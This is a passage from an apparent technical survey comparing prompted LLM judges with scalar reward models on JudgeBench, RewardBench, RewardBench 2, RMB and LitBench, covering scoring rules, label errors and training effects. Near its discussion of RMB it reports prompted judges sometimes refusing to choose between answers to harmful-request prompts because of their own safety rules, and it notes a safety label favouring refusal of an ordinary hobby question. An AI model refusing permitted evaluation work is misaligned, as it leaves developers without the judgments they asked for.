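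| Skywork scalar model, 8B | 59.1% | 64.3% | 76.8% | 50.0% | 62.3% |
| o3-mini (high), Arena-Hard prompt | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

With the plain prompt, the judge is asked only for the label of the better answer. With the Arena-Hard prompt, from the leaderboard of that name, the judge is told to answer the question itself first, then analyse both answers and give a verdict. GPT-4o scored almost six points higher with the Arena-Hard prompt.

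All five scalar reward models in the study scored between 59.4% and 64.3%, ahead of GPT-4o with either prompt. Even the smallest, GRM-Gemma-2B, reached 59.4% with about 2 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues think the scores are close because developers trained these models on similar public preference data, and they suggest that data quality mattered more than model size.

The scalar models did badly on code. Four of the five picked the correct program in 21 of the 42 pairs, the number expected from random guessing, and the fifth got 23. The scalar models' lead over GPT-4o came mainly from the knowledge and reasoning questions.

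Small differences in the table mean little. With 350 pairs, a score near 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way, and one coding pair changes the coding score by 2.4 points. Tan and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by expanding the knowledge category from 154 pairs to 770. The order of six prompted judges stayed the same, although some scores moved by about 4 points.

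Reasoning models were already well ahead of both groups. DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.1% and OpenAI's o1-preview 75.4%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its low reasoning setting, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. These were prompted judges with no training for grading, so even in the published version of the paper, scalar reward models did not outscore the best prompted judges.

The older tests were easier for the same judges. With the Arena-Hard prompt and the same scoring rule, GPT-4o scored 79.5% on pairs from MT-Bench and 91.0% on the ordinary portion of LLMBar, which tests whether judges notice when an answer doesn't follow instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 79.5% and 94.0%. People labeled the MT-Bench pairs, so some of the errors there may be matters of taste.

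### Three evaluators built on Llama 3.1 8B

Three of the evaluators share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, which helps to separate the effect of training from that of a numerical output:

- The ordinary chat version of Llama, with the Arena-Hard prompt, scored 40.9%.
- Skywork's generative judge, which Skywork trained to write verdicts, scored 53.4%.
- Skywork's scalar reward model scored 62.3%.

Training a model to judge appears to add about 13 points, and having it output a number instead of text appears to add another 9. The first gain is plausible, and Tan and colleagues found a similar though smaller gain of 5 points for the 70-billion-parameter version of Skywork's judge. The second gain is harder to interpret. Skywork trained the generative judge on a mixture of public and private examples of judging, and the scalar model on preference pairs, so the training data may account for some of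 the difference. The scoring rule matters even more to this comparison than the training data.

### How two-order scoring affects the comparison

A calculation, which is not in the JudgeBench paper, shows the effect of the rule. Suppose an evaluator can identify the right answer in 40% of the pairs but not in the other 60%. For that 60%, a scalar reward model still gives the two answers different scores, and the right answer gets the higher score half the time. Its expected accuracy is 40% + ½ × 60% = 70%.

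A prompted judge with the same knowledge has to guess twice on each unfamiliar pair. If it guesses afresh each time, both guesses are right in a quarter of cases, so it scores 40% + ¼ × 60% = 55%. If it always falls back on the answer in the first slot, it contradicts itself on every unfamiliar pair and scores 40%. Under *single-order scoring*, which counts each verdict separately or shows each pair only once in a random order, all of these evaluators would score the same:

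| What the evaluator does when it has no idea | Two-order score | Single-order score |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model gives arbitrary scores | 70% | 70% |
| Judge guesses, but picks the same answer in both orders | 70% | 70% |
| Judge guesses afresh in each order | 55% | 70% |
| Judge picks the first slot | 40% | 70% |

A scalar reward model that cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones would score 50%, but a judge that cannot tell them apart could score anywhere from 0% to 50%. A judge that guessed at random each time would score only 25%, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh when they describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with the plain prompt as no better than random guessing.

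Mistral 7B, an open model that served as the base for one of the trained judges, came close to the worst case. With the plain prompt, it chose the first answer in 624 of 700 judgments, and its two-order score was 7.4%. Single-order scoring would have put it close to 50%, which better describes a judge that can barely tell correct answers from wrong ones. With the Arena-Hard prompt, it called a tie in 618 of the 700 judgments and scored 6.6%.

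Ties and technical limits also explain some of the other low scores. PandaLM, an early trained judge, scored 13.1% after declaring 479 ties. JudgeLM could process only 2,048 tokens at once, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of many answers. Its 7-billion-parameter version gave contradictory verdicts on 60% of the pairs.

The published figures are enough to calculate the single-order score of a judge that never declares a tie. When its two verdicts on a pair contradict each other, one is right and the other wrong, so the single-order score is the two-order score plus half the share of contradictory pairs. Skywork's generative judges gave no ties or unreadable verdicts. The 8-billion-parameter judge gave contradictory verdicts on 18.9% of the pairs, so its single-order score is 53.4% plus half of 18.9%, or about 62.9%. The scalar model built on the same base scored 62.3%,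 a difference of two pairs out of 350.

The scalar model's apparent 9-point advantage thus disappears. By the same calculation, Skywork's 70-billion-parameter generative judge rises from 57.4% to 66.6%, slightly above all five scalar reward models. These results are no evidence that a numerical output makes a trained evaluator more accurate. The scalar model was better at giving a consistent answer in uncertain cases, which its design guarantees.

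The figures don't show whether the untrained Llama model would match the scalar model under single-order scoring. To do so, it would need to have contradicted itself on about 43% of the pairs. Tan and colleagues give contradiction rates only for the trained judges (18% to 60%), and the Arena-Hard prompt allows ties, which complicates the calculation. Training probably helped, but the 21-point gap between the untrained judge and the scalar model overstates how much.

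GPT-4o may also have been closer to the scalar models than its score suggests. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) reports that reward models gave the same verdict on JudgeBench 99–100% of the time after the two answers were swapped, while LLM judges ranged from 40% for the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM to 85% for o1-preview, so GPT-4o presumably changed its verdict on at least 15% of the pairs. If all of those changes were between the right answer and the wrong one, its score with the Arena-Hard prompt would be at least 64% when the answers were shown in only one order, level with the best scalar model. This is only a rough estimate, because some of the changes may have been between a winner and a tie.

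Two-order scoring exposes judges whose verdicts depend on the order of the answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) applies an even stricter version, in which a judge must name the right answer both times and a tie earns nothing. But a developer who has to keep one of two answers will keep one even when the judge contradicts itself. If the developer chooses at random in those cases, they will be right half the time, and their overall accuracy will equal the single-order score. The single-order score is therefore the fairer comparison with a scalar reward model.

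Other benchmarks have kept both orders without this penalty. *JudgeSense* (2026) includes every pair in each order and scores the two verdicts separately, so a judge that always answers "A" gets 50%. The extra judges that Li tested saw each pair only once, with the order within the pair chosen at random, so chance is also 50%.

*J4R* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that treats the two orders of a pair as versions of the same problem, and reports that it made judges more consistent and more accurate. In the example above, if a judge only learned to repeat its first guess, its two-order score would rise from 55% to 70% without it getting any better at picking the correct answer.

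### Judging a problem and solving it

To test whether checking an answer is easier than finding one, Tan and colleagues asked four models to solve the JudgeBench questions and compared the results with the same models' scores as judges.

| Model | Solving, overall | Judging, overall | Solving, mathematics | Judging, mathematics | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
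| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

(The paper appears to list Llama's solving scores for mathematics and reasoning the wrong way round. The score of 67.9% corresponds to 38 of the 56 mathematics questions, but no whole number of the 98 reasoning questions gives it.)

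The four models ranked in the same order at solving problems and at judging answers. Their percentages on the two tasks are less comparable, because a judge chooses between only two answers, which makes guessing easier, but also has to give consistent verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped.

Mathematics and coding differed from the overall pattern in opposite directions. All four models judged mathematics better than they solved it, Gemini by 27 points. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in a mathematical solution are relatively easy to spot. A judge also has two worked solutions, so it can look for the step where they differ.

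All four models were better at solving coding problems than at judging solutions to them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a correct program for 88% of the problems but identified the correct one in only 64% of the pairs. A solver can use the method it knows best, whereas a judge has to follow two programs that someone else designed and notice, without running them, that one fails on some unusual input. The scalar reward models scored at chance level on code, which suggests that their training did not teach them to spot such failures either.

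Because judging ability is linked to solving ability, a stronger general model usually makes a stronger prompted judge, with no new training data. Scalar reward models are a partial exception. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 62.3% on answers written by GPT-4o, which is far stronger than the base model Skywork started from. Tan and colleagues conclude that a weak model can be trained as a specialised checker of a stronger one. They did not measure how many of the problems the base model could solve, so it is unclear how far judging ability can exceed solving ability.

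### Pairs from a different model

Using GPT-4o to write all the answers introduces its own bias. JudgeBench keeps only the questions that GPT-4o sometimes, but not always, answers correctly, and other models may be unreliable on different questions.

To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues built 270 new pairs in the same way from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave both sets to five prompted judges, all using the Arena-Hard prompt:

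| Judge | Pairs from GPT-4o | Pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 32.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost 20 points when judging its own answers and fell from first place to third. The other judges lost between 1 and 7 points. Tan and colleagues attribute the general decline to Claude's strength, because a better model's mistakes are harder to find. The new set also has a larger share of knowledge questions (57% compared with 44%), which are among the harder questions for most judges.

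The test therefore puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage, which, along with the scoring rule, probably contributes to its scoring lower (56.6%) than the scalar reward models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not have this disadvantage on the main set, where it tied with the best scalar model at 64.3%. The experiment with Claude's answers did not include scalar reward models, so it doesn't show whether they would have kept their lead over GPT-4o.

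The result also matters for anyone who uses a model to pick the best of several of its own answers. If the model sometimes gets a problem wrong, it is likely to have trouble identifying which of its attempts are wrong.

### Errors in the labels

Some of JudgeBench's labels, which come from answer keys and automatic tests, are wrong or debatable. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for such labels with a statistical method from educational testing. They collected the verdicts of 114 models on seven benchmarks and estimated each model's general ability. On a sound question, more capable models should agree with the label more often than weaker ones, so the label may be wrong if they agree with it less often.

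For each question, Land and Bikel fitted two curves to the verdicts. Under the first, a model of unlimited ability would always agree with the label, and under the second it never would. They flagged the question if the second curve fitted better. On JudgeBench, they flagged 21 of the 241 pairs they analysed, or 9%. Of those 21, 14 were among the 97 pairs in the knowledge category.

They then read the most suspicious cases. One is a knowledge question about how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path to the ground. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the MMLU-Pro answer key gives 198.7. JudgeBench copied the key, so it labels a response of 198.7 correct and one of 202.7 incorrect. Both are wrong, but 202.7 is closer.

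In other cases, both answers are defensible. One question is about how viruses most commonly kill cells. The answer labelled correct is that they trigger the cell's self-destruction, and the other is that they multiply until the cell bursts. Land and Bikel say that textbooks support either answer. GPT-4 Turbo added the second option when MMLU-Pro expanded the original question's choices from four to ten.

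Format errors also survived the double check. In one mathematics pair, both answers reach the correct sum, 14, but neither follows the instruction to write the letter E five times. The answer labelled correct omits the letter, and the one labelled incorrect writes it eight times. In a coding pair, the rejected program failed because it used a library the testing system did not have. The accepted program runs but would be too slow for the original contest.

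A flagged question can still have a correct label, because strong models sometimes agree on a tempting wrong answer. Across all seven benchmarks, 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong or debatable label, compared with 3% of the rest. GPT-5.4 did most of the checking behind these figures, and Land and Bikel acknowledge that it may share the biases of the models it was checking.

A small human review also found many pairs without a clear winner. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines 15 JudgeBench pairs on which two recent judges, one of them GPT-6, both disagreed with the label. The reviewers found no clear winner in 10 of them: both answers were acceptable in 6, neither was acceptable in 2, and the reviewers could not decide in 2. They upheld the label in 4 and agreed with the judges in 1. Of 7 control pairs, they upheld the label in 5 and found no clear winner in 2.

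Errors on this scale have little effect on the comparisons from 2024. If 9% of the labels were reversed at random, an evaluator that judged 65% of the pairs correctly would score 0.65 × 91% + 0.35 × 9% ≈ 62%. A true difference of 10 points between two evaluators would shrink to about 8, but the same evaluator would still be ahead. Label errors matter more for the strongest judges, because even a perfect judge would score only 91%, and a difference of a few points near that level could come from the errors.

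## RewardBench and RewardBench 2: picking the preferred answer

JudgeBench tests only whether an evaluator can find the correct answer. Developers also need an evaluator to notice when an answer ignores an instruction, drifts away from the question or helps with something dangerous. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, built RewardBench in 2024 and RewardBench 2 in 2025 to test for these abilities too. Lambert, who claims in his textbook that judges trail reward models, worked on both. A scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters leads the latest published table for RewardBench 2, although the best prompted judges are clearly better at mathematics.

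### The first RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has 2,985 prompts, mostly from existing tests. Each comes with a better and a worse answer, so guessing which is better scores 50%. The prompts cover ordinary chat, safety, reasoning (mathematics and code) and a section called Chat Hard, largely made up of trick questions from LLMBar meant to fool LLM judges. Older preference datasets form a fifth section with half the weight of the others.

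| Evaluator | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B, scalar reward model | 89.0% | 96.9% | 76.8% | 92.2% | 97.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted judge | 75.4% | 97.6% | 58.9% | 69.2% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B, trained to judge in text | 75.3% | 93.0% | 47.1% | 83.5% | 77.4% | – |

These were the best open models of each kind. Llama 3 matched ArmoRM on ordinary chat but trailed it by 18 to 23 points on Chat Hard, safety and reasoning. Prometheus 2, which was trained on examples of judging, did no better overall than Llama 3. Lambert and colleagues left commercial models, including GPT-4, out of the paper because outsiders could not reproduce their scores.

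RewardBench soon became too easy. Starling-RM-34B ranked first in Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement (March 2024) but is only fifth in the paper's table, with 81.4%. Some sections, such as chat, were nearly solved from the start. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork scores 97.6%, which leaves almost no room to tell strong evaluators apart.

### How RewardBench 2 works

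Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues designed *RewardBench 2* to be harder than the original, and leading models scored about 20 points lower on it. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so developers could not have trained on them. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, and an evaluator gets the point only if it ranks the right one first, so guessing scores 25%.

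The answers come from 20 language models, plus some that people wrote. What counts as wrong, and how the team checked it, differs by domain:

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | How the team checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break one exact instruction | Programs tested each answer, then people reviewed it |
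| Mathematics | 183 | They reach the wrong result | Majority vote among models, then people checked every item |
| Safety | 450 | They comply when they should refuse | GPT-4o applied written criteria, then people checked every item |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | People checked the method but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, but several other answers are right | People wrote and checked the items |

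Some of the mathematics questions are simple. One gives a triangle's angles as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The three wrong answers call it obtuse, and one claims that 80° is greater than 90°. A prompt for precise instruction following asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The wrong answers leave some sentences without one. All four answers to such a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise an evaluator would have to choose between a good answer that breaks the instruction and a poor one that follows it, and it isn't clear which should be preferred.

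One Focus prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong answers are fluent essays about the bombings' effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion. To produce such answers, a language model slightly rewrote the user's question, and an answer was generated for the rewritten version.

Ties needs its own scoring because its questions have several right answers. "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven. A good evaluator should score all seven above any wrong answer, without strongly preferring one to another. Suppose a reward model gives red 3.0, green 2.8, violet 2.5 and brown, which is wrong, 1.0. The lowest right answer beats brown by 1.5 points, and the right answers differ by at most 0.5, so the model passes both parts of the test. If it gave red 5.0 and violet 2.0, it would still rank every right answer above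 brown, but the 3-point gap between red and violet would be larger than the 1-point gap between violet and brown. In RLHF, such a model would push a chatbot towards always answering "red". The Ties score combines the two parts. The overall benchmark score is the unweighted average of the six domains.

Malik and colleagues tested prompted judges in two ways. The judge either saw all four answers and picked the best, or rated each answer separately from 1 to 10. With ratings, a right answer that tied for first earned partial credit (half a point for a two-way tie). They reported whichever method gave each judge the better score, which slightly favours prompted judges. Neither method requires a judge to repeat its verdict with the answers in another order, a requirement that penalised prompted judges on JudgeBench.

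### Results by domain

In the first version of the table, from June 2025, a prompted judge came first. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 77.2%, just ahead of the scalar model QRM-Gemma-2-27B at 76.7%. Older general models did much worse: GPT-4o scored 64.9%, against 73.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The version published at ICLR in 2026 includes newer evaluators, and a scalar model now leads. A selection:

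| Evaluator | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (scalar) | 84.1% | 84.6% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 96.7% | 98.4% | 81.2% |
| LMUnit 72B (trained judge) | 82.1% | 87.2% | 54.4% | 72.7% | 91.3% | 96.8% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) | 79.5% | 75.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% | 88.1% | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (prompted) | 77.7% | 67.4% | 57.5% | 85.2% | 90.9% | 84.1% | 80.9% |
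| QRM-Gemma-2 27B (scalar) | 76.7% | 78.5% | 37.2% | 70.0% | 95.8% | 95.4% | 83.2% |
| INF-ORM 70B (scalar) | 76.5% | 74.1% | 41.9% | 69.9% | 96.4% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 (prompted) | 76.5% | 82.7% | 41.9% | 74.9% | 89.5% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (prompted) | 75.4% | 73.3% | 54.4% | 75.0% | 90.3% | 92.1% | 67.2% |

The Gemini models are far ahead in mathematics, where 2.5 Pro beats the best scalar model by 12 points, or about 22 of the 183 questions. This fits the link on JudgeBench between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to judge answers. The base model also matters for scalar reward models. Among those Malik and colleagues trained, one built on Qwen 2.5 7B, from a family known for mathematics, scored 71.6% in this domain, slightly more than one built on Llama 3.1 70B.

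Prompted judges also used to lead on following precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash beats QRM by 20 points on these, probably because checking, for example, that every sentence ends with an emoji takes close reading, and labellers' general preferences help little. Skywork's new model has since reached 66.3%, but its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is seven prompts out of 160, too few to show that it is better.

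Scalar models lead on safety, and their lead is larger on Focus. Focus accounts for over half of the difference between the top scalar model and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without it, the scalar model would average 81.3% and Gemini 79.3%. But weighting the domains equally helps Gemini, because its best domain is one of the smallest. If every prompt counted equally, the scalar model would score about 89% and Gemini about 80%.

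### What a high score reflects

A scalar model's scores depend heavily on the preference data it learns from. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on two datasets. It scored 93.7% on Focus and 62.9% on factuality with Skywork's data, and 71.3% and 74.3% with data from Ai2's Tulu project. Some of the scalar models' success may come from training on pairs that resemble the test. Skywork selected its data to produce reward models that score highly on existing benchmarks, and Focus follows the method of LLMBar, which supplied most of Chat Hard in the first RewardBench. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers in the Tulu data and also helped to label the factuality questions.

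Malik and colleagues found another sign of this when they compared models' scores on the two benchmarks. The scores were correlated among reward models they had trained themselves, but less so among other developers' models. They suggest that some developers had tuned their models to the first RewardBench. Such tuning need not be deliberate, since a developer who keeps whichever version scores best on a benchmark will end up fitting their models to it.

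The factuality results also show how much a judge's instructions matter. A question stayed in the benchmark only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked which of the four answers was the most accurate, chose the one that GPT-4o had labelled accurate. Yet when Malik and colleagues tested Claude as a judge, it scored only 73.3% on the same questions. It was probably now judging overall quality, and sometimes preferred a more helpful answer that contained a mistake. Tied ratings and random variation could explain some of the disagreement. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy could ask the judge to pick the most accurate answer.

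Deliberate errors may also make the factuality questions easier. The team told a model to include subtle mistakes in some of the wrong answers, and reward models detected these more easily than the mistakes that models make unprompted.

Safety scores partly measure agreement with a policy. In one example, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the label favours the answer that refuses. A judge that treats this as an ordinary hobby question would lose the point. The team removed the categories it considered most debatable, but some judgement calls remain. Malik and colleagues also note that the safety filters of commercial services may have blocked some of these requests. That would lower the scores of prompted judges such as Gemini and Claude without showing that they judge safety badly.

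Using answers from a wide range of models also prevents a distortion that arises because a scalar reward model can favour text from the language model it was built on. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu each ranked answers from their own family slightly higher than the other reward models did. If one model had written all the answers, reward models from its family might have behaved differently from the rest.

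None of this fully explains why such small models do so well. Skywork's 3-billion-parameter model scores 74.7%, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is presumably many times larger. As on JudgeBench, a small model can apparently learn to check the work of stronger ones, but this ability seems more limited in mathematics, where the small models score well below Gemini. High scores also don't guarantee good results in use, since they predicted success at best-of-N selection well but results in RLHF much less well.

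### RMB and labels from GPT-4

The ranking of evaluators also depends on where the labels came from. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 18,000 preference pairs based on real users' prompts, covering 37 kinds of helpful task and 12 kinds of harmful request. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the pairs by writing five features that a good answer to each prompt should have, then scoring answers from 14 models against them. The benchmark leaves out pairs with a very large difference in score as too easy.

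Here prompted judges scored highest. GPT-4o scored 73.8% overall and Qwen2-72B 72.3%, while the best scalar model, Starling-RM-34B, scored 71.2%. ArmoRM, which had beaten a prompted Llama 3 70B by almost 14 points on the first RewardBench, scored 64.6%, below a prompted Llama 3.1 70B at 68.9%. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues concluded that generative models "show great promise in reward modeling".

The source of the labels weakens that conclusion. GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, and the closely related GPT-4o may favor the same answers, although Qwen2's second place shows that this isn't the whole explanation. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on about 75% of a sample of the helpfulness pairs. On all of those pairs, GPT-4o agreed with it 81.5% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 83.8%, and the top scalar model, Eurus-RM-7B, 81.8%. The best evaluators of both kinds thus seem to predict GPT-4 Turbo's preferences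 better than people do, but these scores don't directly measure how well they predict people's preferences.

RMB also includes a best-of-N test, in which an evaluator has to prefer the best answer to each of several worse ones. Scores were 17.5% lower on average than on single pairs, and prompted judges dropped more than scalar models. On harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 76.4% to 51.8%, while Starling, a scalar model, fell from 79.5% to 67.4%. Prompted judges probably dropped more because they make each comparison separately, so every additional answer is another chance to make a mistake, whereas a scalar model scores the best answer only once. Prompted judges also sometimes refused to choose between answers to harmful requests because of their own safety rules.

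### Comparisons from 2026

Scalar models have kept their lead in more recent comparisons. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2 8B at 84.1% on RewardBench 2, compared with 70.1% and 71.0% for two 32-billion-parameter models trained to reason before judging. The Skywork model also does well outside Ai2's benchmarks, scoring 80.0% on JudgeBench, well above every scalar model in the original JudgeBench study.

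A prompted judge can come close to a scalar model if it has good criteria. *Skill-RM* also lists a score of 82.3% for Qwen3-32B when it is given written grading criteria based on the preference dataset HelpSteer3. *CLM-as-a-Judge* reports 73.2% for the same model with an ordinary prompt. The two studies may have calculated their averages differently, but the gap suggests that much of what a scalar model learns from preference data can also be written down as criteria.

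Scores from different papers often can't be compared directly, even when they are reported under the same benchmark name. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and sets aside 500 of the other questions for developing its method. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses only mathematics and safety, and splits each set of four answers into three pairs. Splitting the sets into pairs raises scores considerably on its own. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, it raised Qwen3-32B from 73.2% to 82.7% and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model from 87.6% to 95.0%. The Skywork model is a scalar model, so in each of the 12.4% of sets where it picked the wrong answer, it must have scored at least one wrong answer above the right one. Its 5% error rate per pair equals 0.15 errors per set, so in most of those sets only one wrong answer scored above the right one.

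RewardBench 2 is still hard enough to be useful, and the Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database, which holds results for 188 evaluators, lists it as not saturated. But the prompted judges in the published table date from the first half of 2025, and the strongest in *CLM-as-a-Judge* is Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model from the same period. These results show that a small scalar model can beat the general models of 2025 at picking the preferred answer, but not whether it would beat the much stronger general models of late 2026. The newer models' advantage should be greatest in mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was already ahead.

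## Why models trained on preference data beat untrained judges

Small scalar models seem to do so well on RewardBench 2 because they have learned from preference data, rather than because they return a number. Experiments that change only the training or only the output format support this explanation. A judge that writes its verdict as text roughly matches a scalar model once it has trained on the same labels. The advantage of trained models over untrained judges is most reliable on data that resembles the training data, and it can disappear elsewhere.

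### Changing the training and the output separately

In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), Mahan, Phung and colleagues built all their evaluators from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used two training sets: UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 pairs of answers to general requests, labelled using AI feedback, and UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. They tested each evaluator on pairs held out from its own training set (familiar data) and on RewardBench (unfamiliar data).

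| Llama 3.1 8B used as | UltraFeedback | RewardBench, after UltraFeedback training | UltraInteract | RewardBench reasoning section, after UltraInteract training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, label only | 52.3% | 60.6% | – | – |
| Untrained judge, explains first | 67.8% | 75.2% or 77.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Scalar reward model | 73–74% | below 78.9% | about 94% | below 50% |
| Trained judge, label only | 73–74% | 78.9% | about 94% | 70.8% |
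| Trained judge, reasons first | 73.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% |

(The untrained judge's RewardBench scores do not depend on the training set. The paper gives two overall figures for the judge that explains first.)

The clearest comparison is between the untrained and trained judges that give only a label. On UltraFeedback, the untrained judge did barely better than guessing. Training on the preference labels raised accuracy by about 21 points, roughly matching the scalar model, which gives a number instead of a written label.

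Asking the untrained judge to write an explanation before choosing closed most of the gap, but left it 6 points behind. Mahan and colleagues also took a majority vote over 32 replies from each judge that wrote explanations, which helped the untrained judge's score.

According to the paper's abstract, on familiar data untrained judges trail scalar models by 9–36%, and the trained judge beats untrained judges by 9–31%. These are relative differences, not percentage points. On UltraFeedback, the 9% difference is between 67.8% and 73.9%, a gap of 6 points. On UltraInteract, the scalar model's lead of about 36% is 25 points, and the trained judge's lead of 31% is 21 points.

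According to the abstract, the trained judge also beats scalar models by 10–45% on unfamiliar data. If those figures are relative too, the scalar model scored about 75% on RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback and only about 55% after training on UltraInteract, less than untrained judges scored.

Whether a model outputs a label or a score makes little difference, partly because the two kinds of training are so similar. A judge trained to write only "A" or "B" computes a number for each label, *z*(A) and *z*(B), and converts them into probabilities. If we ignore the tiny probability of any other word, the probability of "A" is sigmoid(*z*(A) − *z*(B)). The training loss is therefore the Bradley–Terry loss, with the numbers for the two labels in place of the two scores. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) derive this link in *GRAM* as part of a new way to train generative reward models. However,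 a scalar model computes each score from one answer alone, whereas the judge computes each number from both answers.

That difference may affect how well the evaluators cope with new data. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds on the same 400,000 preference pairs from a collection called Unified-Feedback:

| Evaluator | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | RewardBench (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3% | 74.1% |
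| Generative, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8% | 80.0% |
| Scalar, Llama 3.2 3B | 68.3% | 72.8% |
| Generative, Llama 3.2 3B | 65.3% | 78.8% |

The scalar models did slightly better than the judges on familiar data and clearly worse on RewardBench. The familiar test has only 1,000 pairs, so the gap of 2 or 3 points could be chance, although it appeared at both model sizes. Wang and colleagues suggest that a scalar model overfits more easily because its task is simpler. A judge has to handle a prompt and two answers at once, which may push it towards more general patterns.

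They did not test that explanation directly, but they tried to make the scalar models generalise better by also training them to produce text. This raised the larger model's RewardBench score to 77.4% and lowered the smaller one's to 71.2%. *RRC* (2026) also reports that a generative model ranked answers better than a scalar one when both were trained on the same labels.

An older experiment found almost no difference between a judge that writes its verdict and one that uses a classification layer. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) trained both versions from the open model Vicuna, using the training data of several existing judges. The version that wrote its verdict scored 82.4% on one test of pairs and 72.4% on another, while the version with a classification layer scored 82.2% and 70.9%. Their verdicts were also far more similar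 to each other than to GPT-4's. Huang and colleagues concluded that a trained judge is in effect a classifier for its particular task, even when it writes text.

These results agree with those on JudgeBench, where Skywork's two evaluators built on Llama 3.1 8B were level under single-order scoring. Producing text can still make training harder. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a failed attempt to train Llama 3.3 70B to write a critique before scoring, although the same model worked well as the base of a scalar reward model.

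### Judging stories and websites

Short stories are a good test of training on preferences because they have no correct answer and readers' tastes are hard to describe. For *LitBench* (2026), Fein, Russo and colleagues collected stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people respond to prompts and vote on each other's stories. They paired stories written for the same prompt and labelled the one with more votes as preferred.

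Votes depend on more than quality, so Fein and colleagues removed two obvious distortions. They kept only pairs in which the more popular story was the newer one, because older stories have had more time to collect votes. The more popular story was also the longer one in 65% of the pairs, so they dropped pairs until length no longer predicted popularity. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 later pairs for testing.

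| Model | Untrained judge | After training on LitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.9% | 78%, as a generative reward model |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | 78%, as a scalar reward model |

Training raised the two small models' accuracy by 18 to 20 points and put them about 5 points ahead of the best untrained judge. Again, a trained model that wrote "A" or "B" did as well as one that gave a score. The untrained judges saw every pair in both orders and their accuracy is the average of the two, so they are not penalised for inconsistency.

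The untrained judges in LitBench date from early 2025 or before. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap in a more recent comparison. Its data comes from Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, whose users ask two hidden models to build a website and vote for the one they prefer. Chi and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on 20,160 votes, starting from Qwen 3.5 9B, and tested it on 6,858 later ones. The best version predicted 70.8% of the votes (the paper's introduction says 70.2%), against 69.1% for the best prompted judge.

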